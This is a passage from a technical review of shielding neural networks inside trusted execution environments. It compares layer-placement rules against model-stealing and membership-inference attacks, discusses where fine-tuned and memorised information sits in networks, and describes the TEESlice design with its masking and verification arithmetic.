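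Zhang and colleagues also had a reason to want the older designs to fail, since their paper proposes TEESlice as a replacement. Their code is public, and the discrepancies in the paper don't affect its main result. The ratio for no shielding is 4.24 in the introduction, 4.26 in the results section and 4.28 in the table, and the table's 12 cases average 4.29. The membership inference figure is 1.36 in the introduction and 1.39 in the table. The introduction's range for existing designs, 3.76 to 3.92, leaves out Serdab's 4.03.

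A plain copy of an unshielded model should agree with the victim on every image, but the agreement for ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 is 95.40%. The paper also gives that victim's accuracy elsewhere as 79.94%, not 81.63%. The unshielded copies may have had some extra training. Using 79.94% as the ceiling would raise each of the four shares for ResNet18 by two or three points. In the preprint's appendix, the Serdab column for misleading images repeats the agreement figures exactly, which looks like a copying error.

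### Later tests and transformers

Sun and colleagues used the same steps, including copying the exposed layers into the public model, when they compared TensorShield with DarkneTZ and Serdab. As the data sets became more complex, stealing accuracy tended to fall and membership accuracy to rise. That fits the explanation above, since a harder task needs more labels to repair the missing layers and leads to more overfitting. Their test confirms that another group can carry out the attack, but it uses the same method and so has the same weak membership baseline.

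*TEESlice* (2024), a longer paper on the system that Zhang and colleagues proposed, reran the benchmark and found that the largest-weights rule was the best of the older rules. An attacker's copies of models shielded by this rule were still 3.85 times as accurate as copies of a fully shielded model. The 2026 review by Tsiatsikas and colleagues cites the original benchmark on the limits of partial shielding but adds no new test.

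There is little evidence on transformers. Zhang and colleagues attacked BART, a language model, on three text-classification tasks. The attacker's copies averaged 81.46% accuracy with no shielding and 56.05% with full shielding. They did not test the four placement rules on BART, so the results show how much full shielding lowers the copies' accuracy, but not how accurate the copies would be under each rule.

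As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of all four rules on a transformer. Part of the reason may be that the older systems do not run transformers. Mao and colleagues list DarkneTZ, Serdab and AegisDNN as having no support for them, and SOTER as having at least some. The rebuilding attack should also work on a transformer that classifies text, because such a model also ends in a layer that sorts activations into classes. A model that generates text may be easier to rebuild, because fine-tuning usually keeps the public model's vocabulary, so the public output layer would fit the exposed layers without any training.

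## Where a trained network keeps its private information

The benchmark attacks rebuilt most of a fine-tuned image classifier no matter which part the four rules hid. Either the rules hide the wrong layers, or no small group of layers holds what the owner wants to protect. Information about individual training examples seems to be spread through the network. The abilities a thief wants are easier to locate, but their location depends on whether the thief can download the model that the network started from.

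### Three meanings of "important"

Papers on partial shielding call a layer important in three senses. In the formulas, A is test accuracy and ‖w‖ is the size of a block of weights (the square root of the sum of their squares).

- **Needed for accuracy.** The network works badly without the layer. An experimenter tests this by resetting the layer to untrained values:

  needed(l) = A(victim) − A(victim with layer l reset)

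- **Changed by private data.** The owner's training moved the layer away from its public counterpart:

  changed(l) = ‖wˡ victim − wˡ public‖ / ‖wˡ public‖

- **Hard to relearn.** An attacker who lacks the layer can't train a good substitute with the answers available:

  hard(l) = A(victim) − A(attacker's copy after training, with layer l hidden)

These measures can disagree about the same layer. A fine-tuned classifier needs its first convolution because every later layer depends on that convolution's output, yet fine-tuning hardly changes the convolution's weights. The classifier's new last layer has no public counterpart, but the benchmark's attacker relearned it from a few hundred of the classifier's outputs.

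| Rule | Sense of "important" it relies on |
|---|---|
| Last layers (DarkneTZ) | Changed by private data, which the rule infers from depth |
| First layers (Serdab, YerbaBuena, Origami) | None of the three; it hides activations that resemble the user's input |
| Random layers (SOTER) | None; it treats the layers as interchangeable |
| Fault-sensitive layers (AegisDNN) | Needed for accuracy |
| Largest weights (Magnitude) | Needed for accuracy |
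| Difference from the public model (TensorShield) | Needed and changed, in its score; hard to relearn, in the simulated attack that sets the stopping point |

Only "hard to relearn" measures theft directly. The other two are useful for choosing a placement only if they predict it.

### Features that transfer to another task

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) reports the clearest experimental evidence that a network's first layers learn general features and its last layers learn features specific to the training task.

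1. Split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet at random into halves A and B, each with 500 classes and about 645,000 images, and train an eight-layer convolutional network on each half.
2. Copy the first n layers of network A into a new network and freeze them, so that training can't change them.
3. Give the remaining layers random weights and train them on B.
4. As a control, repeat the procedure with the first n layers of network B.

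A network trained on B in the normal way was 62.5% accurate. If features from A are general, the hybrid should match that accuracy. It matched almost perfectly with one or two copied layers, lost a little accuracy with three, and lost more with four to seven.

The control also lost accuracy, especially when the cut came after layer 4 or 5, even though its frozen layers came from the same task. Yosinski and colleagues attribute this to co-adaptation, meaning that neighbouring layers had come to depend on each other during training and the new upper layers couldn't relearn that arrangement alone. Co-adaptation explained most of the hybrid's loss at layers 3 to 5, and specialisation most of it at layers 6 and 7. Specialisation also grew with the distance between tasks. When A held only man-made objects and B only natural ones, accuracy dropped 25% by the final layer, compared with 8% for the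 random split.

The experiment measured transferability, meaning how useful one task's features are for another, rather than secrecy. When the control kept six or seven layers, its accuracy returned nearly to normal because the one or two layers above were simple to relearn. The layers nearest the output were therefore both the most specific to their task and among the easiest to replace. However, the relearning used all 645,000 images, far more than a thief with a few hundred queries would have.

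A general layer can also be hard to replace. Yosinski and colleagues froze the first layers at random values, and accuracy fell to near chance once three or more layers were random. They caution that other training settings might have given better results. Early layers are easy for a thief to replace only because someone has published a trained version.

Co-adaptation between layers seems to favour hiding the middle ones, since a substitute has to fit its neighbours. The argument is weaker for a fine-tuned network, because its layers started as the public model's, so a public substitute already fits approximately. A thief can also train the copied layers instead of freezing them. When Yosinski and colleagues did this, the control recovered its accuracy, and hybrids with layers copied from a network trained on A, the other half of the data, scored on average 1.6% higher than a network trained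 only on B.

### Resetting one layer at a time

Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, measured how much a trained network depends on each layer. After training, they replaced one layer's weights with either its original random weights (re-initialising) or new random ones (re-randomising), without retraining the network.

In a small fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, replacing any layer's weights with new random values reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Resetting a layer to its initial weights badly damaged the network only when that layer was the first. The first layer had learned to produce activations that the later layers could classify with nearly untrained weights. VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern, with sensitive early layers and robust late ones.

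The sensitive layers in a ResNet are spread out. A ResNet consists of stages made of blocks, and most blocks have a shortcut that carries their input past them unchanged. The first block of each stage lacks such a shortcut because it changes the size of the activations, and these first blocks tended to be the sensitive ones. The table gives test errors for the other blocks.

| Data set | Network | Error, full network | Error after resetting one block (average) | Error when trained without these blocks |
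|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 8.40% | 9.77% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet152 | 8.54% | 8.74% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 34.74% | 38.54% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet | ResNet152 | 31.74% | 32.42% | 41.50% |

Blocks that survived re-initialising also survived re-randomising, so a thief missing one of these blocks could fill it with random numbers. SOTER selects blocks at random, so it will often shield ones the thief doesn't need. This may help explain why SOTER came last of the four rules when the benchmark moved to the deeper ResNet34 and VGG19.

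However, resetting one layer at a time understates the effect of hiding several. When Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset all of ResNet152's robust blocks together, the network performed poorly. With a different grouping, they could reset about half of its layers at once with much less damage. Redundancy also shrinks as the task gets harder. Leaving the blocks out reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and by 7 to 10 points on ImageNet. Most tests of partial shielding use data sets closer to CIFAR-10, so they probably overstate how redundant a demanding commercial classifier would be.

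The trained ResNets still worked when their last layer was reset to its starting weights, but not when it was given new random ones. During training, the earlier layers had adjusted to the random classifier at the end, so most of what the network learned was in those earlier layers. A fine-tuned classifier usually starts with a new random last layer too, which helps explain why the benchmark's attacker could replace that layer so easily.

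The experiment also gives a reason to doubt rules that choose layers by how far their weights moved during training. In the digit network, this distance did not clearly predict how much the network depended on a layer.

### Whether memorised examples have a location

A network has memorised a training example if it gets the answer right only because the example was in its training data. Membership inference exploits memorisation, so the last-layer rule works only if memorisation happens near the output.

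Earlier studies supported that view. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) measured an image's prediction depth, the earliest layer at which comparing the image's activations with those of other images already gives the network's answer. They found that mislabelled images reached their answer only in the final few layers, and concluded that "early layers generalize while later layers memorize".

Maini, Mozer and colleagues tested the claim more directly in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023). They gave 10% of the training images random wrong labels, which a network could match only by memorising them. They trained two ResNets and a small vision transformer on small-image data sets, mainly CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, and ran three tests on the layers.

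- They split each layer's gradient into the part from mislabelled images and the part from correctly labelled ones. No layer received markedly more from the mislabelled images. Across all layers, that 10% of the data contributed about as much to the gradients as the other 90%.
- Rewinding a layer means replacing it with the version from an earlier point in training. The network got fewer than 20% of the wrong labels "right" before epoch 30, yet rewinding the final layers to before that point barely affected the memorised answers.
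- They reset one layer, froze the others and retrained the reset layer on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, although the new layer had never seen those images.

The retraining test is closest to the thief's situation, because substitute layers trained without the memorised examples restored the network's memorised answers. Maini and colleagues point out that the test is conclusive only when those answers return, which means the other layers must hold the information. If the answers don't return, retraining may have found a different solution.

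These results are consistent with the prediction depth results if the two methods measure different things. Early layers could give an unusual image a distinctive activation that only the last layers turn into a label. The label would then become readable only near the end of the network, even though the weights of many layers helped store it.

Maini and colleagues switched off individual neurons (or whole channels, in convolutions), most influential first, until the network changed its answer for an image. This took 5.1 neurons on average for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Memorisation of one image therefore depends on few neurons, but these are scattered over several layers and differ between images, so a shield would have to cover neurons in many layers to hide them all.

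Mislabelled images are an extreme case. The researchers repeated the layer tests on unusual but correctly labelled images, about 1,000 of them in CIFAR-10, and found that memorisation was spread out in the same way. These images are closer to the records that membership inference finds in practice.

*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) trained transformers to memorise wrong labels in 12 text-classification tasks and found that the layers involved depended on the task. It suggests that studies disagree about where memorisation happens partly because they define it differently. *SoK: Memorisation in machine learning* (2023), a survey, interprets the earlier literature as evidence that memorisation can be localised, but notes that there is no consensus on the details.

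Layer-by-layer membership attacks are consistent with the information being spread across layers. Nasr and colleagues' attack on AlexNet worked almost equally well with the gradients of any of the last four layers, and hiding LeNet-5's only fully connected layer with GradSec left most of the membership signal in place. The benchmark's copies also kept the victim's overfitting, even with a substitute last layer.

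Where memorisation happens also depends on how the owner trains the network. Maini and colleagues reserved some neurons for individual examples and activated them only when those examples came up in training. Switching these neurons off after training reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10's mislabelled images from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%. Accuracy on correctly labelled training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, mostly because the network began to misclassify ambiguous or unusual ones.

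### What fine-tuning changes in a transformer

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each has an attention part, which lets tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward part (MLP), which processes each token separately. In most measurements from 2025 and 2026, fine-tuning changes the later blocks more than the earlier ones, as in image classifiers.

In the open language model OLMo2-13B, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found minimal changes in the early layers and steadily larger changes after the midpoint. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) applied the relative measure defined above to a transformer that models orbits, and found a change below 0.02 in blocks 0 to 4 and above 0.10 in blocks 5 to 10. In a model with 120 billion parameters, *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (2026) found more than half of the change in the last third of the network, a modest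 concentration compared with the one third that an even spread would put there.

Where a model's private information sits depends on the part of the block as well as the block's depth. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared three Llama models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that feed-forward weights changed substantially more on average than attention weights. *Fix How It Acts* found only 6% of the change in attention. It also compared two models stored in different number formats. Feed-forward components shared by all tokens carried 43% of the change in the 16-bit model and none in the other, whose format prevented changes to them. Phones usually store compressed weights, so the format can affect where the private part of a model ends up.

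Adapting a model to a new language breaks the usual pattern. *Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) reports that teaching an existing model Tibetan changed two parts most: the embedding table, which turns tokens into numbers before the first block, and the output layer. Feed-forward weights in layers 21 to 23 came next. The study measured the total change in each matrix, which favours large matrices such as the embedding table and output layer. Even so, an owner who left the embedding table unshielded, assuming that a language model's first weights are always generic, would expose one of the parts that private training had changed most.

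The layers that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the ones that matter most. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape* (2025) compared weight changes with gains in accuracy across many fine-tuned models. The changes grew towards the output, but their correlation with the gains peaked at around 60% of the network's depth. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found the largest changes in activations in roughly the last tenth of the layers, but the layers it estimated to cause the model's answers were distributed differently. Hiding the layers that changed most would therefore tend to protect layers too close to the output. However, neither study simulated theft, and a correlation doesn't show that hiding the middle layers would prevent it.

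*SecureInfer* (2025) chooses what to shield by component, keeping parts such as feed-forward blocks and attention projections inside SGX and running the rest on a GPU. It generated 8.44 tokens a second, compared with 1.81 entirely inside the TEE and 17.40 on the GPU alone. Its theft test is weak evidence about the choice of components, because the attacker only queried the model and never used the exposed weights. Hiding weights doesn't change what such an attacker sees, so the drop in the attack's success must come from the system's other defence, which adds randomness to the answers.

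### Hiding early or late layers of a language model

The most direct comparison is by Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*. They consider a vendor who installs a private language model on a customer's machines and wants to hide as few layers as possible. Their attacker knows the architecture, copies every exposed layer, fills the hidden ones with random weights and trains the resulting model on about 51,000 questions and answers. They score each copy on 16 benchmarks and divide its results by the original model's.

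| Victim model | First layers hidden (share of parameters) | Last layer hidden (share of parameters) | Everything hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-70B | 21.9% (2.50%) | 77.9% (1.25%) | 22.8% |
| Llama2-7B | 25.3% (3.16%) | 86.5% (3.16%) | 25.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5% (3.16%) | 73.7% (3.16%) | 22.8% |
| Phi-2 | 23.9% (6.25%) | 88.9% (3.16%) | 22.4% |

A score near 22% means the attacker recovered almost none of the model's abilities. The score comes from multiple-choice tests, where even a broken model is sometimes right, and the copies scored about zero on code and mathematics. Hiding one early layer of Llama2-7B therefore protected its abilities about as well as hiding the whole model, while hiding one late layer protected very little. The difference grew with more queries. With 500,000 examples, the copy with a substitute last layer recovered 96.9% of the victim's performance, but the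 copy with a substitute first layer stayed at 25.8%.

The best position for the hidden layers varies between models. In Llama2-7B, the copy scored near 20% when the hidden layer came before about the fourteenth, and higher when it came later. In Phi-2, only the first position gave strong protection. In OPT-350M, a much smaller model, hiding middle layers worked best.

Huang, Li and colleagues support the advantage of early layers with a theorem. In an infinitely deep transformer, replacing a layer before some critical depth with randomly drawn weights almost surely makes the final representations of all tokens point along a single line, which destroys the information in them. The theorem covers a simplified network with attention and no feed-forward parts. It also applies however tightly the random weights cluster around the true ones, so it can't be used to judge how hard a real layer is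 to relearn, and the experiments are better evidence.

Their method for choosing how many layers to hide fills the hidden layers with random weights, measures the model's error before any training, and stops adding layers once the error is within 5% of a fully random model's. This is a re-randomising test, so it measures whether the network needs the layers. In four models with 1.3 billion or more parameters, it predicted the attacker's eventual success closely, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.98. In OPT-350M the correlation was only −0.33. For a large model, what the network needs may therefore be a good guide to what an attacker can't relearn, provided that the attacker starts from random weights.

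That condition limits the result to models with no public relative. If the owner fine-tuned a public language model, a thief can fill in the hidden layers with the public weights. Fine-tuning usually changes the early layers least, so hiding them would probably do little to stop such a thief, as the benchmark found for image classifiers. Before owners of fine-tuned models could rely on the language model results, someone would need to repeat the attacks with the hidden layers starting from the public parent's weights. Huang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the same defence also leaves membership inference unsolved.

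## How much must be shielded before the protection is real

If a placement rule leaks too much, the model's owner can keep the rule and shield more of the network. Zhang and colleagues tested how much of the network must be shielded under each of the four rules before an attacker does no better than against a fully shielded model. Stopping model stealing usually required shielding the whole network. Membership inference took less shielding, but that result depends heavily on how the leak is measured.

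### The cheapest setting that is safe enough

Zhang and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem:

C* = argmin Utility(C), subject to |Security(C) − Security_black| < Δ

C is a setting of one rule, such as "the last five layers". Security(C) is the attack's accuracy under that setting, Security_black is the whole-model baseline, and Δ is the difference the owner will tolerate. Utility(C) is the shielded share of computation, so lower is better, despite the name. As written, the formula also excludes settings where the attack does much worse than the baseline. An owner would welcome those settings, so the sensible constraint is Security(C) − Security_black < Δ.

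The answer can be very sensitive to Δ. The accuracies below are invented, for two networks that leak almost equally.

| Shielded share of computation | Copy of network A | Copy of network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 25% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 40% | 20.8% | 21.2% |
| 70% | 20.7% | 21.1% |
| 100% (baseline) | 20.0% | 20.0% |

With a tolerance of 1 point, network A needs 40% shielded and network B needs 100%, although their copies never differ by more than 0.4 points. With a tolerance of 2 points, both need 40%.

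### Counting operations

Zhang and colleagues count the multiplications and additions in each layer. A layer takes in c_in feature maps, or channels, and outputs c_out maps of size h by w. A convolution's filters measure k by k.

- Convolution: 2 × c_in × k² × h × w × c_out
- Fully connected layer: 2 × c_in × c_out
- Batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map: 2 × c_in × h × w

A 3 by 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32 by 32 map needs 2 × 64 × 9 × 32 × 32 × 64 operations, or about 75.5 million. A fully connected layer that turns 512 numbers into 100 class scores needs 2 × 512 × 100, or about 0.1 million. Shielding the last layer therefore takes little computation, even though the fully connected layer has more weights than the convolution (51,200 compared with 36,864). The convolution uses each weight at 1,024 positions in the map, while the fully connected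 layer uses each weight once.

The operation count stands in for running time. Zhang and colleagues checked on Intel SGX that inference time always rose with the shielded share, and they cite earlier work for a TEE that computes about 30 times as slowly as a GPU. If s is the shielded share and transfers cost nothing, a partly shielded network runs faster than a fully shielded one by a factor of

30 / (30s + 1 − s)

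Shielding half of the operations therefore makes the network only about twice as fast as shielding all of them. On phones, where the speed gap between the TEE and the accelerator is often smaller, the gain would be smaller.

### The required shares

Zhang and colleagues repeated the surrogate attack at a range of settings for each rule. They moved the boundary of the first-layer and last-layer rules one convolution or residual block at a time, and raised the share of largest weights or random layers in steps from 0 to 100%. The table gives the average share needed across AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16 on four data sets, with the speed-up calculated from the formula above.

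| Shielded part | Share needed against stealing | Speed-up over full shielding | Share needed against membership inference | Speed-up over full shielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layers | 82% | 1.2× | 17% | 5.2× |
| First layers | 95% | 1.1× | 68% | 1.4× |
| Largest weights | 91% | 1.1× | 56% | 1.7× |
| Random layers | 95% | 1.0× | 42% | 2.3× |

The stealing averages make partial shielding look more feasible than it was. Four rules on 12 pairs of network and data set make 48 combinations. In 35 of them, only shielding the whole network met the target, and the averages are below 100% because of the other 13.

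Those 13 follow no obvious pattern. The table below shows the share that the last-layer rule needed against stealing.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | UTKFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 100% | 39% | 39% |
| ResNet18 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 37% |
| VGG16 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 69% |

AlexNet needs 100% shielding on CIFAR-10 but 39% on STL-10, though both data sets have ten classes of similar objects. ResNet18 and VGG16 need 100% on STL-10, so that data set isn't always easier to protect. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody can predict the right setting without running the attack. Some of the jumps may be threshold effects like the one in the invented example, where a tiny difference in the copy's accuracy raises the required shielding from 40% to 100%.

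The preprint's appendix repeats the test on ResNet34 and VGG19. The average share of computation that had to be shielded to prevent stealing was 84% when shielding the last layers, 91% for the first layers, 70% for the largest weights and 99% for random layers. The 70% average includes ResNet34 on UTKFace, where shielding 5% was enough. This was one of the networks that the attack copied poorly even at the recommended setting, so the 5% may reflect a failed attack.

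### What the two attacks imply for each rule

Shielding the last layers is the only partial-shielding rule that saves a lot of time, and only against membership inference. Even there, shielding the classification layer alone, which accounts for less than 0.01% of the operations, was not enough. ResNet18 needed 24% of its operations shielded on all four data sets, which matches the share in the last of its four stages.

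The 24% figure counts only operations, and shielding the last stage is harder once memory is included. That stage holds about 8.4 million of ResNet18's 11.17 million weights. At four bytes each, they take up about 34 MB, more than twice the 14 MiB that DarkneTZ's trusted application had. To fit them in that space, an owner would have to compress the weights to one byte each or load them in pieces.

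The high shares show that an owner can't expect a Serdab-style design, which shields the first layers, to also protect the model or its training data. They have no bearing on how well the design hides the user's input.

To protect against either attack, the largest-weights rule must shield far more than its recommended 1% of weights. At 56% or 91%, it no longer keeps the work in the TEE small, which was its main attraction, and every layer's output still has to cross the TEE boundary.

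Random selection gave the most erratic results against membership inference. It needed 73% shielding for ResNet18 on three data sets, but 0.1% for VGG16 on CIFAR-100 and UTKFace. The VGG16 figures are probably low mainly because the attack was weak. At SOTER's recommended setting on CIFAR-100, the attack was 50.10% accurate, about the same as guessing. Yet the surrogate did contain membership information, because it classified the victim's training images 41.21 percentage points more accurately than its test images. An attacker who called every correctly classified image a member would have been about 70.6% accurate.

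### How the measure of leakage changes the membership figures

This problem extends beyond VGG16. The appendix also reports the share that must be shielded to close the surrogate's gap between training and test accuracy. Averaged over the same 12 cases, it is 76% for the last layers, 99% for the largest weights, 97% for random layers and more than 99% for the first layers. By that measure, stopping membership leakage takes about as much shielding as stopping theft.

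However, closing the gap completely is too strict a target, because the labels alone reveal some information about membership. The benchmark's 50.00% baseline also ignores this leakage, and correcting it would lower the required shares. With only the classification layer shielded, the surrogate attack did no better than the gap attack in six of the 12 cases, including all four with AlexNet. Shielding that layer alone would have been enough in those cases if the gap attack were the baseline.

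The 17% figure is therefore unreliable for choosing a safe setting, because a better baseline would lower it in some cases and a better attack would raise it in others. Nobody appears to have rerun the search with both.

### What the tolerance and the query budget do to the figures

Zhang and colleagues give no number for the tolerance Δ, which makes their shares hard to compare with other results. Sun and colleagues used 1% for TensorShield. A strict tolerance suits an owner who wants every benefit of full shielding, but it may be too strict for one who only needs the stolen copy to be commercially useless. If a stolen copy of the CIFAR-100 ResNet18 were 30% accurate, the protection would fail the test, since the baseline is 15.41%, but the copy would hardly compete with a victim model that is 81.63% accurate.

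The baseline is also uncertain by more than a point. When Zhang and colleagues attacked their own system, which exposes no privately trained weights, the copy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was 17.33%, 25.63% or 31.40% accurate, depending on which architecture the attacker started from. An owner who measures the baseline with only one starting architecture could easily set a target several points too high or too low.

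The required share also depends on the attacker's query budget. As the budget grows, a copy built only from the model's answers improves, and the exposed weights help the attacker less. With enough queries, that copy would match the victim model. The smallest shielded share within the tolerance would then be zero, but only because full shielding would no longer protect anything.

SEAL's experiments fit this pattern. Against a thief with 45,000 labelled images, encrypting 40% of each layer matched full encryption, but even full encryption left the copy about 75% accurate. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the largest-weights rule needed 91% against an attacker with a few hundred queries. The tests also differ in that SEAL's thief had no public model and kept the copied weights frozen. Shielding a small share protects the model well only if full encryption would also keep the copy's accuracy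 low.

### Whether an owner can find the setting in advance

An owner with only one network to protect can find the right setting by experiment with little computation. Zhang and colleagues argue that finding it this way is "prohibitively expensive" because there are so many combinations of models and data sets, and their longer paper, *TEESlice*, repeats the argument. That argument holds for anyone who wants a rule that works for every network.

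In the CIFAR-100 tests, training the victim model took 100 passes through 50,000 images, or 5 million image passes. Simulating one theft takes 100 passes through at most 500 images, or at most 50,000 image passes, which is 1% of the training total. ResNet18 has about ten places to cut between its blocks, so testing every last-layer setting would take about a tenth as much computation as one training run. Checking membership inference would add at least one full training run, for a stand-in model whose training data the owner can use to build the attack.

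TensorShield's shortened search takes even less computation. Even if the owner tried all 21 of ResNet18's tensors and used the maximum of 20 passes each time, the search would take about 4% of the computation of one training run, not counting the final trimming of the protected share. Sun and colleagues report that deciding where each tensor should run takes less than 10 seconds. They give a total of 1 hour 25 minutes for the one-off speed measurements on the Raspberry Pi 3B+, but the steps they list add up to 2 hours 23 minutes.

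An owner can therefore find the setting in advance, if one exists. For the four older rules, the search would usually end with shielding the whole network. Sun and colleagues argue that choosing individual tensors makes a partial setting possible, and give the example of ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, where they protected 8% of the weights.

That 8% isn't directly comparable with the 82% to 95% in the table, because it is a share of weights and the table gives shares of operations. By the formulas above, the first convolution and first two stages of ResNet18 hold about 6% of the weights but account for about 52% of the operations. Shielding mostly early layers could therefore protect few weights but still put most of the computation inside the TEE. On CIFAR-100, TensorShield took about 41% as long as running the whole model in the TEE, a smaller saving than 8% suggests.

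A search also protects only against the attacks that the owner simulates. For AlexNet on STL-10, shielding the last layers, which made up 39% of the computation, was enough to make the stolen copy as inaccurate as one built against full shielding. But an attacker can use a copy to craft images that mislead the victim model, and reducing that attack to the full-shielding baseline required shielding 100% of the computation. An owner who cares about both attacks would have to run the search for each and shield the larger share.

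## Avoiding the choice by separating private weights before training or shielding everything

Most placement rules could stop theft only by shielding nearly the whole network. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the owner training the network on private data before splitting it. Training adjusts the weights in every layer, so whatever runs outside the TEE carries some of the private information.

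This argument is too strong if taken literally, because TensorShield's results suggest that an owner can expose most of a network and still stop a particular attack. But someone may invent a better attack after the phones have shipped. If the exposed weights were never trained on private data, no attack on those weights can extract that data.

### How TEESlice builds a model around a public one

TEESlice, proposed by Zhang and colleagues, separates the private weights before training instead of choosing which layers to shield afterward. It keeps a public pretrained network, the backbone, unchanged and trains small added layers, called slices, on the private data. The idea of the slices comes from NetTailor, a training method not designed for TEEs.

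1. Add slices that carry activations from one backbone layer to another one or two layers further on. Each slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it connects to.
2. Multiply each slice's output by a trainable number α, which measures the slice's importance.
3. Train the slices and their α values on the private data, with a penalty for size as well as for errors.
4. Remove every slice whose α is below a threshold. Zhang and colleagues use 0.05, following NetTailor.
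5. Measure the accuracy. If it exceeds 99% of the accuracy of an ordinary fine-tuned network, save the model and remove a few more of the least important slices.
6. Retrain, then repeat step 5 for a fixed number of rounds.

At inference, the GPU computes the backbone's convolutions and fully connected layers. The TEE computes the slices and the non-linear steps, such as ReLU, and masks every activation it sends out. The masking follows Slalom. The TEE rounds an activation to whole numbers h, adds random numbers r and keeps the remainder after division by a large prime p:

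hₑ = (h + r) mod p

For example, a layer might have weights (2, 3), an activation (4, 1), a mask (90, 50) and p = 101. The GPU receives (94, 51) and returns 2 × 94 + 3 × 51 = 341, which has a remainder of 38 when divided by 101. The TEE has already calculated that the mask alone gives 330, which has a remainder of 27. It subtracts 27 from 38 to get 11, the correct answer.

The TEE can also catch a GPU that returns false results. For a weight matrix W, it keeps a secret random vector s and the product Ws, which it computes in advance. If the GPU claims that hW = y, the TEE checks that

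y · s = h · (Ws)

This takes two short multiplications instead of a full matrix product, and a false y passes only by luck.

Computing each layer's output for r in advance takes as much arithmetic as running the layer. The TEE can do this while the device is idle, or the owner can do it on a server and send the results. For ResNet18 and a 32-by-32 image, the results come to more than half a million numbers, or over 2 MB at four bytes each. The image is only 3 KB, so downloading the results to a phone would use far more data than sending the image to a server.

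### Results on image classifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested TEESlice on their own benchmark, with ResNet18 as the backbone for every task. Stolen copies were on average 1.23 times as accurate as copies of a fully shielded model, and membership inference was 50% accurate, the same as under full shielding. The slices accounted for 4.95% of the computation on average.

The attacker could have downloaded the backbone anyway, so the 1.23 is not a sign that it leaks. The copies were more accurate than the baseline in eight of the 12 cases and less accurate in four. These differences probably come from the architecture that the attacker started from, which also moved the baseline by several points in other tests. When the attacker had up to 30,000 answers, the accuracy of the copies did not differ significantly between TEESlice and full shielding. The 50% has the same weakness as the benchmark's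 membership baseline, because an attacker can still run the gap attack on the labels.

The table averages results over the four data sets for each network. The speed column compares TEESlice, on a desktop PC with Intel's SGX and an Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card, with the original network running entirely in SGX. The accuracy and speed averages reflect both TEESlice and a change of network, because an owner of AlexNet or VGG16 ends up with a model built on ResNet18.

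| Original network | Change in accuracy | Computation shielded | Speed-up over full shielding | Copy's accuracy, relative to full shielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | +2.8 points | 10.0% | 8.3× | 1.05× |
| ResNet18 | −1.2 points | 4.4% | 7.6× | 1.19× |
| VGG16 | +0.4 points | 0.5% | 39.5× | 1.45× |

Only the ResNet18 row compares models built on the same network. Zhang and colleagues report an average relative accuracy loss of 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, but in that average gains on VGG16 offset losses on ResNet18. On CIFAR-100, ResNet18 fell from 79.94% to 76.79%. Three of the four ResNet18 models lost more than the 1% that the pruning procedure is meant to allow. The average speed-up of 18.37 times comes mostly from VGG16, and part of that comes from switching networks, since a fully shielded ResNet18 already runs five times as fast as a fully shielded VGG16.

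The share of computation also understates the TEE's work. In a breakdown of TEESlice's running time, the GPU's work on the backbone took 2.84%, the slices took 40.49%, moving data between the TEE and the GPU took 35.61%, and the non-linear steps took 20.96%. TEESlice on ResNet18 therefore ran at only about a fifth of the speed of an unprotected GPU, though it still processed 47 to 65 images a second.

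### A public backbone under a private last layer

eNNclave, a system from 2020, had already tried to keep all the private weights in the TEE. It uses public weights for the exposed layers and puts only the last layers, which hold everything private, inside. When Zhang and colleagues tested this arrangement with a single private layer, accuracy fell by 34% on average.

The comparison shows why TEESlice needs slices at many depths. A single layer at the end can only sort the activations that the public network produces, so it can't help if those activations don't separate the owner's classes. Slices at earlier depths can adjust the activations before they reach the last layer. However, the size of the loss may depend on the test. Zhang and colleagues describe replacing the earlier layers with public ones but don't mention refitting the last layer afterwards, and a layer fitted to one set of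 activations works badly on another.

### Slices for language models

The 2024 journal version, *TEESlice*, repeats the tests on 20 network and data set pairs. The copies were 1.32 times as accurate as the baseline, and the shielded share was 3.44%. The paper also adapts the method to transformers, using LoRA adapters as the slices. Training an α for each adapter proved difficult, so the pruning step removes the adapters whose weights have the smallest sum of absolute values.

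Attention is harder to move to the GPU, because it multiplies two activations, the queries q and the keys k, instead of an activation and a fixed weight matrix. If the TEE masks both, the GPU computes

(q + r₁)(k + r₂) = qk + qr₂ + r₁k + r₁r₂

The TEE can prepare only r₁r₂ in advance. The terms qr₂ and r₁k depend on the user's input, and computing them takes at least as much work as computing qk itself. The paper's solution is to replace some attention modules with linear attention, a variant that uses only fixed weights and is less accurate. During training, each module mixes the two kinds:

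output = β × ordinary attention + (1 − β) × linear attention

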